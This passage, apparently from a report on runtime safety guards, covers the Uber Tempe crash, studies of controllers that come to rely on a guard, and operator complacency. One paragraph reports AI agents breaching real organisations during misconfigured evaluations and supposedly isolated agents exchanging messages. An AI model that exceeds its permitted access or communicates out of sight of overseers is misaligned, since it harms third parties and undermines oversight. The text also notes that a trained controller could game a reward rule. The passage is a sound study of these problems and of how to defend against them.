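Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking that every part still sends its "heartbeat", a regular signal that shows it is running. This can catch a dead sensor, but not one that is still running and reports a wrong distance that seems plausible.

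A separate sensor gives better protection, as long as no shared cause makes both fail. Even then, the system has to interpret what its sensors detect. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that later checks use. In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the pedestrian several seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly misjudged what she was and where she was going.

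### When doing nothing is dangerous

Many guards depend on a harmless default, such as refusing a request or stopping. Hobbs and colleagues note that a spacecraft may instead need a safe orbit around the object it is approaching, and that a tiny disturbance can push a machine out of some safe states. A fast-moving car also needs time to stop safely, and doing nothing is dangerous until it has stopped.

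On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system and one human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds:

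| Time before impact | Speed | How the system classified her | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | About 44.7 mph | Vehicle or unknown object, with several changes | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
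| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | The operator turned the wheel |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving across the road. Without them, it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane.

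#### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

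The concern was reasonable, because sudden braking can be dangerous when another car is close behind. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking. But at 43 mph, the car covered almost 19 metres during the one-second delay.

After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking hard would make the crash less severe.

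A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much these limits mattered. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have reached that point at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s,

or about 17 mph. But the second limit let the braking build up by only 5 m/s² each second. Even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. Both limits reduced the harm that a false alarm could do, and both also weakened the response to a real emergency.

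Uber later removed the delay and let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a crash. It also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, to 20 m/s² per second, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Earlier recognition would have helped more. In Uber's own simulation, updated software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

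Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At the lower speed, the car needs less distance to stop and has more time to check a hazard. For a machine with no harmless default, engineers may have to limit its speed so that the fallback has enough time to work.

### Learning to depend on the guard

A controller trained behind a guard can come to depend on it and do much worse when the guard is off. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers under different conditions, some with a guard and some without, then tested them with the guard on and off.

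One task was to balance a pendulum. The others were to dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions by coming within 20 metres of a target at no more than 0.2 m/s. The guard enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the spacecraft approached. The next table gives results for one learning algorithm and one Simplex guard. Some controllers lost points in training whenever the guard intervened.

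| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with guard on | Success with guard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence was clearest in the two-dimensional docking task, where success without penalties fell from 92% to 34%. Penalties reduced the drop but didn't prevent it. Dependence also varied between controllers trained the same way from different random starting values, so a test of one controller is weak evidence about another.

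The pendulum results seem to contradict those of Phan and colleagues, in which every controller trained on the guard's replacement actions failed without the guard. This may be because the pendulum controllers in this table learned from the actions they requested, even when the guard carried out different ones.

Training without a guard and penalising every broken safety rule worked most consistently. This is only practical in simulation, because the controller has to break the rules to learn from the penalties. For training on a real machine, Hamilton and colleagues recommend keeping the guard on and penalising its interventions. Simplex guards with a precomputed safe set produced the controllers that depended on the guard least. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because a Simplex guard intervenes at the last moment, which leaves the controller more freedom to explore.

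#### Gaps in the rule

Trial-and-error learning can also find behaviour that satisfies a rule without achieving its purpose. In the pendulum task, an attempt ended as soon as the pendulum leaned too far. If most scores had been negative, a controller might have learned to drop the pendulum quickly to stop losing points, so Hamilton and colleagues kept most of them positive.

A guard's rule can also permit failures. The formula for the docking speed limit allows about 0.24 m/s at 20 metres from the target, but any arrival above 0.2 m/s counts as a crash in the task. A spacecraft could stay within the guard's limit and still crash at 0.22 m/s. Tests with the guard on can reveal this kind of problem if they measure crashes as well as violations of the guard's rule.

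#### Keeping the guard on permanently

A controller's dependence on its guard may not matter if the guard is always present. *Learning When to Act* (2026) treats the guard as a permanent safety floor that the controller can use to perform better. The experiment trained controllers to send commands as rarely as possible. With the guard and its penalties, the best pendulum controller waited 0.385 seconds between commands on average, compared with 0.266 seconds without them. For a cart that balances a pole, the wait was 0.308 seconds with the guard and 0.167 without. But a controller that relies on the guard can fail if someone later switches it off or installs it incorrectly.

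### Limits that are missing in use

The car in Tempe had a second guard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brakes also had no rule for choosing between two conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems by changing its radar frequency and adding a priority rule for braking commands. It then left Volvo's system on.

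Missing limits have also affected tests of AI agents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The same month, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages. In both cases, the agents were less isolated than the test required.

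Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the limits on the deployed system. Before each session, a program could attempt a harmless forbidden action and start the session only if the limit blocks it. This would catch a guard that someone had left off, but it would show only that the limit blocks that one action. To handle a guard that shuts down later, the system can stop the AI component when it no longer receives the guard's regular heartbeat signal.

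It also helps to have software enforce a limit instead of leaving it to people. Uber's driving system would start only on routes the company had mapped, but the company relied on operators to follow its rule against testing in heavy rain or snow.

### How people respond to guards

People may switch off a guard that raises false alarms. One pilot predicted this for Auto GCAS, though a single prediction doesn't establish how often it happens. Engineers may also weaken a guard to avoid false alarms, as the delay in Uber's braking shows.

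Removing the off switch may not solve the problem. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could switch it off and because they knew it was 98% reliable. They add that people tend to expect machines to be perfect at first and quickly lose trust when they see errors. Engineers therefore have good reason to reduce a guard's false alarms before people start using it.

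People may also pay less attention because they expect a machine to catch problems. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and she looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash.

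The evidence that automation may make people careless goes beyond one distracted operator. Uber had caught 18 others breaking its phone policy in less than a year, even though it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. The job also gave operators long periods with little to do. The woman in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

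The physicians in Biro's study had a similar false sense of security. Most of the 20 missed errors in the AI drafts, yet 16 agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload and 15 considered them safe. The summaries of the study give no results for physicians who wrote their own replies, so they don't show whether the drafts made the physicians less careful.

Telling people to stay alert isn't enough. Uber had trained its operators to keep their hands near the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. About five months before the crash, it had also gone from two people per test car to one. The NTSB found that this change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime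 and sends a report to a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.
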